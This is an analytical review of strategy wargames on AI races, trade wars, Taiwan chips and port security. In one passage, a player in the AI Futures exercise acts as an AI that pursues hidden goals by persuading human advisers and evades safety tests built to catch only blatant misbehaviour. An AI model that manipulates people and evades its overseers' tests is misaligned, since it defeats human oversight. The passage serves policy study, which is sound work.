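Commerce plays a smaller role in *Intelligence Rising*, which has a much longer track record. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried it as a free-form role-play in 2017 and added structure in 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, that three of the game's creators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

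Players usually form four teams of two or three people. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team takes two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams make these decisions before learning what the others have chosen, and can keep them secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, using dice and each team's budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

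Technology advances along two lanes. One leads to systems with better language skills and understanding of how the world works, and the other to systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has several levels, and each new level makes new products possible. These products bring "concerns", the game's word for harmful side effects such as disinformation. Unaddressed concerns lower a shared score for global stability. At the fourth level, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did.

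A team that deploys such a system has to roll for its safety. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if even one system is unsafe. This matters for using the game to study market concentration, because the rule makes having fewer developers look safer almost regardless of what the players do. If each system had a hypothetical 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that every system is safe would be 80 percent with one developer, 64 percent with two, and 51 percent with three.

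The rule may well be right, since one dangerous system could be enough to cause a disaster. But it treats the developers' chances as independent. If they all used the same safety methods, their systems would tend to succeed or fail together, and extra developers would add less risk. The game also has no customers who could leave a careless company for a careful one, and Gertz and Kilcrease see this ability to switch as a main advantage of having several sellers.

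### What the companies did in 43 games

Companies nearly always raced one another when their research was public. They poached researchers and put most of their effort into more capable systems, but used much of their negotiating time to tell both governments how much safety mattered. Near the end, they tried to persuade governments to pay for the safety work they had postponed. This was the closest thing to a market response in the 43 games. A company that expects the state to pay for safety later has a reason to delay its own spending, so planning a safety subsidy might at first reduce private spending on safety.

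No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of immediate safety worries, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well. In some games, players paused earlier, before anyone had reached that level. Those games often ended better, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that such caution is less realistic.

The final decision also comes in the last turn, when a company no longer has a reputation to protect. Anthropic could still expect to sell other models after it withheld Mythos. Withholding Mythos was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the most powerful technology in history, so it doesn't refute the games' results, but it is a reason to distrust decisions that players make in the last turn.

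Companies usually sided with their own governments. The Chinese government and its company often behaved as one team and planned their turns at the same table, though the facilitators had introduced them as separate. American companies wanted something in return for cooperating, such as favourable regulation, and acted without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese companies did. Most of the players were European or American, so the Chinese companies' obedience may reflect Western assumptions about China.

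The American government and American companies often clashed over autonomous weapons. Sometimes the company refused to build them, but in quite a few games it agreed in exchange for resources. In the real dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a rival made its own deal. A four-team game with one Chinese company has room for only one American company. The American government has to reach an agreement with that company or go without, and the company can reject terms without worrying that a rival will accept them. Adding a second American company would probably change these negotiations more than refining the technology lanes would.

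The results on nationalisation are harder to interpret. In the games, nationalisation was easier in China than in the West, and it often gave the Chinese side an advantage. The American government more commonly ended up in a partnership with its companies late in the game, in which the companies tended to keep the final decision on deployment and the state provided protection. When an American team tried to nationalise a company outright, the facilitators made it pass extra checks, for example one for opposition in Congress and another for the company's legal challenge. A real president would face both obstacles, but the facilitators also differed in how they handled such attempts, and the finding that nationalisation is hard in America largely reflects what they already believed. The terms of the partnerships are more informative because the players had to negotiate them.

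International agreements to slow down or share the technology were rare, and somebody usually broke them. The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply, and cheating is harder if the teams have put effort into verification. Agreements can fail often even when each party is likely to comply. If four parties each keep their word with a probability of 84 percent, independently of one another, the agreement breaks half the time. The secret question may also encourage cheating by presenting it as an ordinary option to players who might not have thought of it.

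Government teams were slow, and were often still working on disinformation and data rules while companies were automating large numbers of jobs. This was partly because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would run ahead unless governments acted early. The limit of two actions in two years explains more of the delay, because a real government can write an export rule, sign a contract and hold a hearing in the same week. The players also contributed to the delay by failing to use even those two actions on future problems.

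### What the record leaves out

Each turn covers two years, so the game doesn't show most ordinary business, such as a model leading the market for four months. A company's budget is an abstract number that isn't based on prices or customers. Start-ups appear only as occasional shocks, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider a weakness because small companies were producing many of the best AI products. They also say the game poorly represents the rise of open-weight developers, such as Mistral and Meta.

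Players often objected when a single company became rich enough to dominate the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are unsure whether this was good economic judgment or a failure of imagination, and point out that the East India Company once held comparable power. The objection limits the games as a way to study market concentration, because players who find a monopoly implausible won't prepare a policy for one.

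The evidence comes mostly from the facilitators' memories. Three facilitators designed the game, ran it, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They had written records for 17 of the 43 games. A fourth colleague questioned them in a structured way, which helped, but their recollections weren't independent because they had been exchanging lessons for years.

The participants were younger, richer and better educated than most people, and many came from groups already worried about AI. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. Four games took place with groups from AI companies and two with insurers, but the published patterns combine all the groups, so readers can't compare them. The differences between groups may matter, because players with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from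 policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets.

The game's designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected, partly to unsettle the players, but by 2024 that pace had proved closer to reality than their own forecasts. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Gruetzemacher says that a game takes four to five hours and that attempts at a much shorter version haven't worked. He also says that the race in the game depends heavily on who holds power in Washington. This may partly reflect what players think of the two parties, since the facilitators found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

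### A seat for the AI

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a plan to postpone superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040. Under the plan, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The plan draws partly on tabletop exercises and on conversations with policymakers and experts at the leading companies.

In the group's exercise, people play the American and Chinese governments, Europe, the leading AI companies and the community of safety researchers. Another person plays the AI and draws its goals at random from a set in which some match what its developers want, some conflict with it and some are a mixture. This is an advance on treating AI as a product, because the AI can pursue its own strategy against the companies that sell it.

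One participant has described two sessions in which different governments were cautious. In the first, the script made American leaders far more worried and more competent than most people expect. They led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, the others behaved as the players thought they really would, and the AIs won easily.

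Bargaining power explains much of the difference. The United States has most of the computing power, so if talks fail it will probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China therefore gains from almost any agreement that gives it a share of the benefits. When China proposes the agreement, it has little to offer an American government and a leading company that both think they can win. In the first session, China couldn't persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal because they were afraid of opposing Washington.

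Two sessions are too few to establish this, and they differed in more than which country was cautious. The second script also made American dominance unacceptable to China, so there were fewer agreements China could sign. The story started only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time, and some of those involved thought China's player could have been bolder. A script in which America is cautious can test whether a pause could last once a willing government has proposed it, but not whether America would actually be cautious.

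The AI player relied mainly on persuasion. Once AIs were capable enough, everyone important had AI advisers, and the AIs used every quarrel between people to advance their own goals. American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they looked mainly for blatant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. A charming player can win arguments that a real AI might lose, though a real AI could also be more persuasive than the player.

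The exercise closely tracks who controls computing power, which is useful for studying markets. One company's AIs made up about 20 percent of the world's AI population at the start and more than half at one point. The five largest groups of AIs controlled around 90 percent of the world's computing power and money. Open access for the public made little difference to the outcome in that session.

At one stage of the exercise, missile strikes destroyed data centres, and Taiwan became more important because it makes most new chips. If Taiwan's monthly production equals 3 percent of the world's existing computing power, and three-quarters of that power disappears, the same production equals 12 percent of what remains. A new kind of AI that needed a new kind of chip could have a similar effect, because it would make existing chips less valuable and give more power to whoever produces the new ones.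 Export officials could introduce such a change during a market game. The exercise otherwise has little to offer them, because its companies compete for control of the future and hardly at all for customers.

### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's series focuses on officials and omits the companies. The format predates the current concern about AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how senior national security officials worked through an imaginary crisis with representatives of the telecommunications and information systems industries. RAND had already used the method to study nuclear proliferation.

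In the AI version, a facilitator acts as national security adviser to the committee of officials, staff present the options, and sessions last two hours. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 sessions in the first year or so, covering nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 people per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

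Two Moonshots is the scenario that covers companies in the most depth. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes it after six runs. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that its system has crossed a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

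The participants first had to decide whether to believe two technical claims, one implied by China's timetable and one made openly by the company. The government had no quick way to check either. The participants also debated what was holding American companies back. Many recommended public investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

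The deeper disagreement was about the value of reaching AGI first. Some participants thought the first country to do so would gain a lasting advantage, and they wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Others worried more about the technology itself and were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Participants' definitions of "AGI" affected how much time they thought they had, and therefore which policies they favored. The participants wanted the government to be able to assess claims about AGI quickly and to have a framework for dealing with AI companies before a crisis.

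These findings about officials are useful, but the game shows very little about companies, because the company in Two Moonshots makes one request and has no player to bargain for it. No one plays its American rivals either. If the government gave one developer public money and classified data, the others might demand the same terms, go to court or cut their own investment. An official could leave the exercise thinking the only question was whether to help the company, even though its rivals' reactions might matter most.

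Adding a few players would turn it into a market game. One player could run the company and know from a private sheet whether the claim was true. Another could run a rival that disputes it. The officials could try to design an offer that only an honest company would accept. To use invented numbers, they might pay 10 immediately but charge a penalty of 15 if the system fails an independent test. A company with a 90 percent chance of passing expects to gain 8.5 and accepts. A bluffing company with a 20 percent chance expects to lose 2 and should refuse. A desperate company might accept anyway, because it will be bankrupt before the penalty is due. Officials are more likely to discover that problem when they face a player who needs the money.

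RAND's other AI scenarios also put the decisions in officials' hands:

- In Viral Uplift, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten times with 119 participants, an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic, and players gave the highest priority to early warning systems.
- In Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran four times, AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack, and players' responses depended on whom they blamed for it.
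- In the European exercises with the state-backed FlowGPT, officials had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and purchases as leverage to get more information.

The European suggestion is a form of market shaping, and a game with a company player could test it. The developer might hand over the information or decide that government contracts are no longer worth the trouble.

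### When businesses come to the table

In April 2026, the US Army held an exercise with technology executives. According to Breaking Defense, the scenario was a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027 that had grown into a cyber war against American military networks. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the Army wanted advice on where to invest in automated defences. Some of the advisers sell such defences, so they had a commercial reason to recommend them. The Army probably learned a lot about what the technology can do, but it would have learned more about the market if it had also made the executives bid against one another for a fixed budget.

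RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario gives the private sector decisions to make. According to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a summary on a public discussion site, players act as leaders of businesses and civil society organisations and deal with problems that AI has caused.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) combines the results with those of a second scenario, Economic Crisis. Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 games of the two scenarios, with participants from government, business and civil society. Sytsma concludes that AGI could disrupt the economy and society faster than the government could respond with any tool it now has. In nearly every game, players warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs very quickly and that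 existing safety nets might not cope.

The warnings are strikingly consistent, but an executive who predicts mass layoffs in a discussion has only told the organisers what she fears. If a game gave her a payroll, a competitor that had just automated its call centres and an official offering a wage subsidy, she would have to show what she would do. Governments need evidence of what companies would do to set the size of the subsidy and to judge whether companies would take it and dismiss people anyway.

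In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) ask what private organisations could do about AI risks without waiting for new laws. They draw on published research, interviews and five RAND exercises. They propose, among other measures, that large buyers, investors and insurers include safety in their conditions. A bank could demand evidence of safety before buying a model, an investor could examine a developer's risk management before investing, and an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that has no risk management. Gertz and Kilcrease also place much of their hope in pressure from buyers, investors and insurers.

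In early free-form trials of *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, the designers tried adding teams and found that those which could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it had few useful actions and seldom affected the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this as a sign that a handful of governments and companies hold most of the power in the real world too.

That may be true, but the game's format could have produced the same result. Customers and insurers have power over a company only if it needs their money or insurance, and an unstructured story without financial accounts gives them nothing to withhold. Organisers could test this fairly easily by giving a developer a loan to repay and a large customer who won't buy uninsured products, then letting an insurer set the terms. If the developer changes its safety plans, buyers and insurers have the influence that Cibralic and colleagues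 hope for. If it finds a less demanding insurer or sells to someone else, officials will learn how companies might escape that pressure.

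## Economic wargames between states: chips, tariffs and Taiwan

The AI strategy games leave out most of the ordinary economics of prices and trade. Economic wargames between states include more of both, and one of them, a CNAS trade game, can be compared unusually directly with real events. CNAS ran it on 17 March 2025, about a year before Gertz and Kilcrease proposed games about AI markets. Two weeks after the game, President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, on what he called Liberation Day.

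### A trade war played in a day

Five teams took part. One played the United States and another played China. The Europe team covered the European Commission, the EU's member states and the United Kingdom, and the North America team covered Canada and Mexico. The fifth played the rest of the world, except Russia and other "rogue states". The players were former senior trade officials, economists, military and regional experts, and people who had worked in the Trump administration. They played high-level officials in economic and foreign policy ministries.

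Kilcrease and Gertz wanted to learn whether foreign governments would retaliate, negotiate or give in, so the scenario itself imposed most of the American tariffs. It began with those Trump had already placed on Canada, Mexico, China and imported metals, then added a "reciprocal" programme that raised tariffs by 10 to 20 percent on average. Pressure grew in the second turn, and the third took place just before closely contested midterm elections, while an invented food crisis pushed up prices. The US team could add tariffs or bargain them away if the result fitted Trump's America First policy. The organisers played Trump and could overturn any decision his officials made.

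By the end, the players thought the US team had clearly won. It had reached agreements in which Europe, North America and several other countries promised to buy more, invest more and depend less on China. Kilcrease and Gertz drew four lessons from this, the first about the pull of the American market.

Players on the other teams thought the United States could hurt them more than they could hurt it. Most prepared to retaliate but tried to negotiate first. They never formed a bloc against the United States, and Kilcrease and Gertz compare their problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting alone although all would do better by cooperating. As an invented example, suppose two exporting countries each lose 4 if both hold out and 6 if both settle. If only one settles, it loses 2 and the other loses 12. Each country does better by settling whatever the other does, so both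 settle and lose 6 instead of 4.

The adjudication may have strengthened this lesson, because markers piled up fastest on the board for trade-dependent countries and their players could see that they needed a deal. But the markers had a basis in fact, since more than three-quarters of Canada's and Mexico's trade goes to the United States.

Governments also kept security quarrels out of the trade talks to some extent. When the organisers announced American military exercises around Greenland, the Europe team called them a demonstration of NATO's strength and said it looked forward to joining in future. Players warned that a more open threat could make this approach impossible.

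The third lesson was that negotiators reached more agreements when they were flexible and widened the agenda. The US team was willing to trade away tariffs aimed at unfair practices, but reluctant to drop those meant to raise revenue or bring factories home. Other teams therefore offered things besides lower tariffs. North America proposed a "Fortress USMCA", named after the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement, with closer ties within the region and tougher rules to keep Chinese goods from entering through it.

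China gained little from the quarrel. Most teams turned to it only after the US team had rebuffed them, and they usually tried to reduce their dependence on America by trading more with one another. The clearest exception was Vietnam, which courted China after the US team refused it tariff relief. Most countries on the rest-of-the-world team also rejected American requests to help expel China from the World Trade Organization.

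### What happened after Liberation Day

The players were right about most governments' initial reactions. The European Union held back its planned retaliation once Trump paused the new tariffs, and Canada kept negotiating while he talked of making it the 51st state. In summer 2025 European leaders accepted a lopsided trade deal, mostly to keep the United States committed to their security. Kilcrease and Gertz review these events in CNAS's *A Year After Liberation Day, Can Trump's Trade Wars Be Salvaged?* (2026).

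This success is a little less impressive because the trade war had already started. By the day of the game, Canada, Mexico and China all faced new tariffs, and experts could watch how their governments behaved. The players also hedged by trading with one another, which is better evidence because the EU has since signed a free trade agreement with India, and CNAS reports that other governments are also trying to rely less on the American market.

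The game most seriously underestimated China's strength. In the game, the US and China teams signed a limited deal that both regarded as short-term, and other countries' agreements excluded China. In reality, China quickly retaliated with tariffs and sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the United States had to withdraw some of its harsher measures. Kilcrease and Gertz report nothing comparable in the game.

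The board may be part of the reason, because its focus on trade dependence makes the United States look strong. But a factory may have to stop work if it can't get an essential metal, even one that is cheap and makes up little of trade. If the adjudicators had also kept a list of inputs that each side could cut off, the China team would have had an obvious weapon. A game about AI chips would need a similar list.

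Events supported only part of the lesson about security. Trump threatened European countries with trade penalties in order to acquire Greenland, which went well beyond the military exercises in the game. Europe didn't give way, and it repeatedly delayed implementing its side of the trade deal. The players had expected some breaking point of this kind but never reached it in the game.

The real US government also behaved differently from the US team, which had kept tariffs high and steady and removed them only in exchange for concessions. Trump announced higher tariffs than investors expected, and they sold American shares and government bonds. A week after the announcement, he paused most of the tariffs. He then opened investigations into chips, medicines and other goods, and announced and paused a 50 percent tariff on Europe. He also made new threats against countries that had already reached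 agreements.

Kilcrease and Gertz argue that a threat works only if the other side believes that giving in will end it. Suppose a tariff costs a country 10 and a concession to remove it costs 5. If the chance of another tariff of the same size is above one half, the country expects to lose more by conceding than by living with the first tariff. Refusing is also attractive if Trump might back down on his own. If there is a 60 percent chance that he will, the expected cost of refusing is 4, compared with 5 for conceding.

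Nobody has tried the US team's strategy in the real world, so events have neither confirmed nor refuted the game's hopeful ending. In their retrospective, Kilcrease and Gertz lean towards the view that the game was right and the president spoiled the outcome, writing that the administration "fumbled its opportunity". But they also warn against treating the result as a prediction, and CNAS ran the game only once.

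One moment in the game did closely resemble 2025. Halfway through, the organisers, acting as Trump, posted on social media that he would seek a "big, beautiful deal" with China. The US team had to pause its tougher measures, and the other teams stopped work on theirs until they knew what he wanted. As a result, the final agreements were much weaker on China. The organisers invented the post, but the players chose how to respond, and they reacted much as real allies later did. A second session with an erratic president in every turn would have been easy to add and very useful.

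An earlier exercise, CSIS's *Beyond the Brink* (2019), reached a more pessimistic conclusion about America and China. It combined a model of economic conflict with simulations and predicted continued escalation, no substantial trade deal and a partial separation of the two economies. Its forecast has held up better than the trade game's ending, although it covered a narrower question.

### Deals that only companies can carry out

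No team in the trade game played a company. This matters most for the promised purchases and investments, because a government can order its own fighter jets from America but usually can't make a private carmaker build a factory in Ohio. The tariffs meant to bring production home also depend on how companies respond. A manufacturer that expects the next president to remove a tariff may pay it for a few years rather than build a factory, which has to earn money for much longer.

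Several real companies announced investments in the United States early in Trump's second term. Kilcrease and Gertz could not tell whether the companies had coordinated with their home governments or were trying to get ahead of American policy. If the companies acted for their own reasons, their governments were offering Trump something he would have received anyway.

Many companies had also stockpiled goods, so the tariffs did not begin to show in American inflation figures until mid-July 2025. A president can therefore announce a tariff and face little public anger about prices for months, while investors react the same day. The game's first two turns were six months apart, which makes it hard to see either effect.

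The scenario deliberately excluded lawsuits as well. In reality, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency economic powers, after small importers and others sued. Leaving out the courts kept the game focused on diplomacy, but it also removed the most effective action any company took against the tariffs. A game about AI markets would have the same gap if it left out lawsuits, since an AI company can sue over a procurement ban or an export rule.

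### A shortage of advanced chips

Companies were more central to an earlier CNAS game about semiconductors, though still nobody played them. *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes the game, which was held virtually in April 2021 with 30 participants from government, industry and civil society. They formed three teams, representing an American task force and coordinating committees in China and Taiwan. CNAS wanted to know how China could gain control of Taiwan's chip industry without starting a war.

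The scenario began in January 2025, during a political crisis over American support for Taiwan. Corrupted code stopped production at three TSMC factories, and nobody could tell whether a software failure or a cyberattack was responsible. The factories stayed closed for two months, causing a worldwide shortage of the most advanced chips. Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make them.

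The teams played four turns, each representing one year. For every move, they named an action, a target and the effect they wanted. The China team might launch a cyberattack (the action) on the air filters of a TSMC factory (the target) to stop it making its newest chips (the effect). CNAS staff decided whether moves succeeded, using rules based on a simplified model of the industry. The staff also tracked public opinion, each country's level of technology, its companies' finances, chip production and chip demand.

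The China team used rewards and pressure. Zafar's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* reports that the team offered access to Chinese markets, incentives for foreign experts and subsidies for joint research, while keeping restrictions on Taiwanese farm exports and tourism. The team also bought stakes in TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, to get preferential access to chips. It used military power to support these efforts or to distract from them.

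The Taiwan team increased both American and Chinese dependence on TSMC and wanted European countries to have a stake in the chip industry too. This strategy follows the "silicon shield" theory, which holds that no country will risk a war that would cut off its own supply of chips.

The US team expected Taiwan to go along with its plans. *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (Barnes, 2022) reports that the US team wanted to bring Taiwanese chip engineers to safety in America, but the Taiwan team feared a brain drain and resisted. Talks about sharing technology and building the most advanced factories abroad also failed and damaged relations. This disagreement between allies is the game's most convincing result, because it came from the players' own choices. It is also a clear warning to American officials who thought moving chip production was a purely technical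 problem.

The finding that countries can't succeed alone is weaker, because the rules gave cooperative moves a higher chance of success. If a move had a hypothetical 40 percent chance alone and 70 percent with a partner, teams acting alone would fail more often even if every player made excellent decisions. CNAS (2022) lists the failure of unilateral action among its four main findings, and Becca Wasser, who helped design the game, told Barnes that whatever the United States tried by itself "really fell flat". The rule is plausible, particularly for sanctions, but the game isn't separate evidence for it, because CNAS wrote the rule into the game.

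Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) raises two further objections. The first is that CNAS doesn't explain how pressure short of war would give China control of the industry, which would require people in Taiwan to make the decisions Beijing wants. They have often refused to do so under similar pressure. The second is that chips are a minor motive for China, which wanted Taiwan long before TSMC existed. Xi Jinping would almost certainly refuse to accept Taiwan's permanent independence in exchange for a secure supply of chips. If this is right, the silicon shield protects Taiwan less than the Taiwan team hoped, although an interrupted chip supply would still be a serious problem for everyone else.

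### TSMC as a target

TSMC appeared in the game as something to attack, buy or protect. The index of financial health recorded damage to companies, but no player could decide how TSMC would respond. Industry experts took part, but every team represented a government.

Several results therefore depend on the company and its staff doing what a government decided. When the Taiwan team refused to let advanced production leave the island, that decision also bound TSMC. When the China team bought shares, ownership counted as a route to scarce chips, although a real board might refuse to favour one shareholder over customers who pay more. The game also did not account for whether the engineers would want to move to America.

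Real companies showed more independence. TSMC was already building a factory in Arizona when the report came out, and in December 2022 it tripled its planned investment there. Atlantic Council's *US China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023) notes that the American memory-chip maker Micron pledged up to $100 billion for a factory in New York. The Arizona expansion shows that the United States could make progress by dealing directly with TSMC, which was impossible in the game. It doesn't disprove the game's result about Taiwan's government, since a company can build abroad and still keep its newest technology at home.

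TSMC also has factories in China. *Star Hostage* (Brazil, 2025) reports that its Nanjing plant has been making fairly advanced chips since 2018, and that engineers and support staff appear to move in significant numbers between TSMC's Chinese factories and Chinese-owned ones. Chinese companies can therefore gain expertise by hiring people, without a cyberattack or share purchase. A game would need a labour market to show this.

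Export controls have had similar side effects. After the United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed a version for Chinese customers that exchanged data with other chips just slowly enough to satisfy the rule. The government tightened the rule a year later. In a game without companies, an export control works as written until another government responds, so officials playing it would never encounter this workaround.

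A later Taiwan wargame had the same gap, more dramatically. Feng (2025) reported that the Taiwan team offered China a truce. Taiwan's president would resign, American troops would leave, and the island would open its chip industry to China and stop complying with American export controls. In return, China would promise never to invade. TSMC would have had to carry out much of this bargain, at the risk of losing American customers and the foreign equipment its factories need. A player with the company's accounts might have warned the Taiwan team that the industry it was offering China could soon stop working.

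### Economic pressure on Taiwan

In June 2023, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a larger game about a crisis in which both sides tried to avoid fighting. Thirty experts played nearly a dozen countries over two days, according to the MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games*. *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China* (Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2023) describes the game, whose players included economists, former officials and business leaders. Representatives of the US government watched.

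In the scenario, Taiwan has elected a president who favours a separate identity for the island. China responds with military exercises near Taiwan's ports and demands that trade with Taiwan follow Chinese customs rules. The American president wants an economic response that avoids military conflict. The players made three moves, each covering a year.

In the first year, the US team redirected its tariffs toward China's high-tech industries and expanded financial sanctions. The China team restricted exports of industrial materials, including chemicals needed to make medicines, and sold American financial assets. The sale may have been defensive, but it added to the impression that China was attacking. America's allies ignored the Chinese customs rules but did not yet join the sanctions.

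The conflict spread in the second year. The United States froze some Chinese banks' assets, restricted exports of high-tech parts and services, and organised its allies to stop direct investment in China. China spent more at home and worked with India and Russia to get around the sanctions. It also offered Europe better trade terms while hinting that it might support Russia's war in Ukraine. The Europeans focused far more on the threat than on the offer and increased their support for Taiwan. Japan sent its coast guard to escort ships and banned exports of high-tech equipment to China.

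In the third year, China offered to end the conflict if Taiwan handed over detailed customs data, which would have meant a symbolic loss of sovereignty. It was also considering export restrictions so damaging to its own economy that one participant called them a "murder-suicide package". The United States and its allies backed military escorts for ships. The game ended before anyone knew whether Taiwan would give in or the two sides would start fighting.

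MIT estimated with a macroeconomic model that the conflict would lower world output in 2027 by about $4.3 trillion, or 4 percent.

| Economy | Output in 2027 compared with the forecast without a conflict |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 32 percent lower |
| China | 11 percent lower ($2.2 trillion) |
| United States | 4 percent lower ($905 billion) |

China and the United States account for almost three-quarters of the world's loss, but Taiwan loses by far the most for its size. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world more, about $10.6 trillion in the first year by Bloomberg Economics' (2026) estimate. The MIT figures are less certain than they look because they come from one sequence of moves by one group of players. Another group might have settled in the first year or blockaded the island in the second.

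The US team was surprised by its dependence on basic Chinese materials, since officials tend to focus on advanced technology. China's real rare-earth controls two years later exploited the same kind of weakness. The exercise was less accurate about how long China could keep up the pressure. After the first year, the China team struggled to find measures that would hurt the United States without hurting China at least as much, but in 2025 the real Chinese government had a measure that forced the United States to retreat. Much of the difference may be because China faced a growing coalition in the game, while in reality it faced an American government that was also quarrelling with its allies.

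### A single plan, and the companies it depends on

Gilboy and Heginbotham conclude that the United States needs a single plan for economic conflict, modelled on the integrated plan it once had for nuclear war. Officials would choose targets for sanctions in advance, agree on them with allies and rehearse the plan in exercises. They would also warn China publicly what to expect. Gilboy and Heginbotham think heavy sanctions work best when countries impose them early and all at once, because gradual pressure gives the other side time to adapt.

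Advance planning is sensible whether or not they are right about timing. *On Day One* (Bromley and Freymann, 2024), which outlines its own plan, puts China's goods exports in 2023 at $3.38 trillion, of which $427 billion, or about one-eighth, went to the United States. Allies control access to many of the other markets that matter. Kilcrease reached a similar conclusion from a separate CNAS game about sanctions on China, in which the United States had severely limited options when it acted without partners (CNAS, 2023). Officials would need months to negotiate an agreement with allies, and in a crisis they might have days.

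The MIT game gives much weaker support for early, heavy sanctions. The teams escalated step by step, so nobody saw what would have happened if the allies had imposed all the sanctions in the first year. China might have backed down or turned to the murder-suicide package two years sooner. Testing this would require replaying the same scenario with the plan already in place, preferably several times.

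Companies complicate the plan further. The business leaders at MIT played countries, so no company could decide for itself whether to obey a ban on investment or route its goods through India. The second-year ban assumes that businesses would comply, and the pressure would be weaker if they moved money through subsidiaries elsewhere. Investors might also leave long before any government ordered them to, and a game with one-year turns can't show a panic that is over in a week. CSIS's *Scared Strait* reports that in a separate set of exercises, where financial firms answered for themselves, hedge funds expected to start selling within hours of a collision between two fighter jets.

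Gilboy and Heginbotham want companies to respond to the plan, and expect public warnings to encourage them to find suppliers outside China, as aircraft makers had largely done by 2023 and drug makers had not. That would make the United States harder to coerce, but it could also weaken the American threat of sanctions. If a sanction would cut off $100 billion of trade and companies have already moved $60 billion of it elsewhere, China has only $40 billion left to lose. Officials can't judge which effect would be larger without knowing which companies would leave early, and nobody in the game played those companies.

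## Crisis exercises with companies: ports, oil and medical supplies

The CNAS and MIT games left companies out, but crisis exercises about ports, oil and pandemics have included companies or people who used to run them. Real crises later hit the same markets, so the exercises' warnings can be checked against what happened.

### Closing every port

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and the Conference Board, a business research group, held a port security wargame in Washington on 2 and 3 October 2002. Marine Link's *Drill Shows Port Vulnerability* (2002) reports 85 participants from government and industry. According to FreightWaves' *Wargame Points Up Need for Public-Private Port Security Action*, the companies included the insurer AIG, the shipping line Maersk, Chiquita and Motorola. They dealt with officials from Customs, the Coast Guard, the Defense Department and the port authorities.

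*Security in Maritime Transport*, a report for the OECD (Crist, 2003), gives a day-by-day account of the exercise, which began when a radioactive "dirty bomb" fell off a truck at the Port of Los Angeles. The players shut that port and the one in Savannah, where police had arrested three suspects, and the carriers halted most of their services for 24 hours. On day 4, workers in Minneapolis found a second bomb in a container that had come through Canada, and Customs closed every port and border crossing indefinitely.

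By day 8, petrol prices had soared because ships could not deliver fuel, and factories were closing for lack of parts. Los Angeles asked to divert its waiting ships to Canada and Mexico. A joint task force of officials and companies agreed on day 10 which containers to inspect first, and the ports reopened on day 12. On day 20, a container of imported wine exploded on a train in Chicago, trading stopped on Wall Street, and the carriers called a second halt. The queue of ships lasted until day 52 and the backlog of containers until day 92. The organisers put the total loss by then at $58 billion.

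A single decision closed the ports, but they stayed closed longer because the players could not agree on who had the authority to reopen them. The players also had no quick way to show that the ports were safe. Inspectors could physically check only a fifth of incoming containers, even working around the clock with help from the National Guard. To be certain the ports were safe, officials would have had to keep them closed far longer than the economy could withstand.

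### The bill for a closed port

The game was played during a real closure, when a labour dispute shut the major West Coast ports from 29 September to 9 October 2002. In *The Economic Costs of Disruptions in Container Shipments*, a Congressional Budget Office study, Arnold, Cammarata and colleagues (2006) report that almost all the delayed ships landed within the following month and that the effect on the year's trade was minimal. The game's backlog of ships took 40 days to clear after the ports reopened, which is reasonably close given that its closure covered the whole country and a second attack interrupted the recovery.

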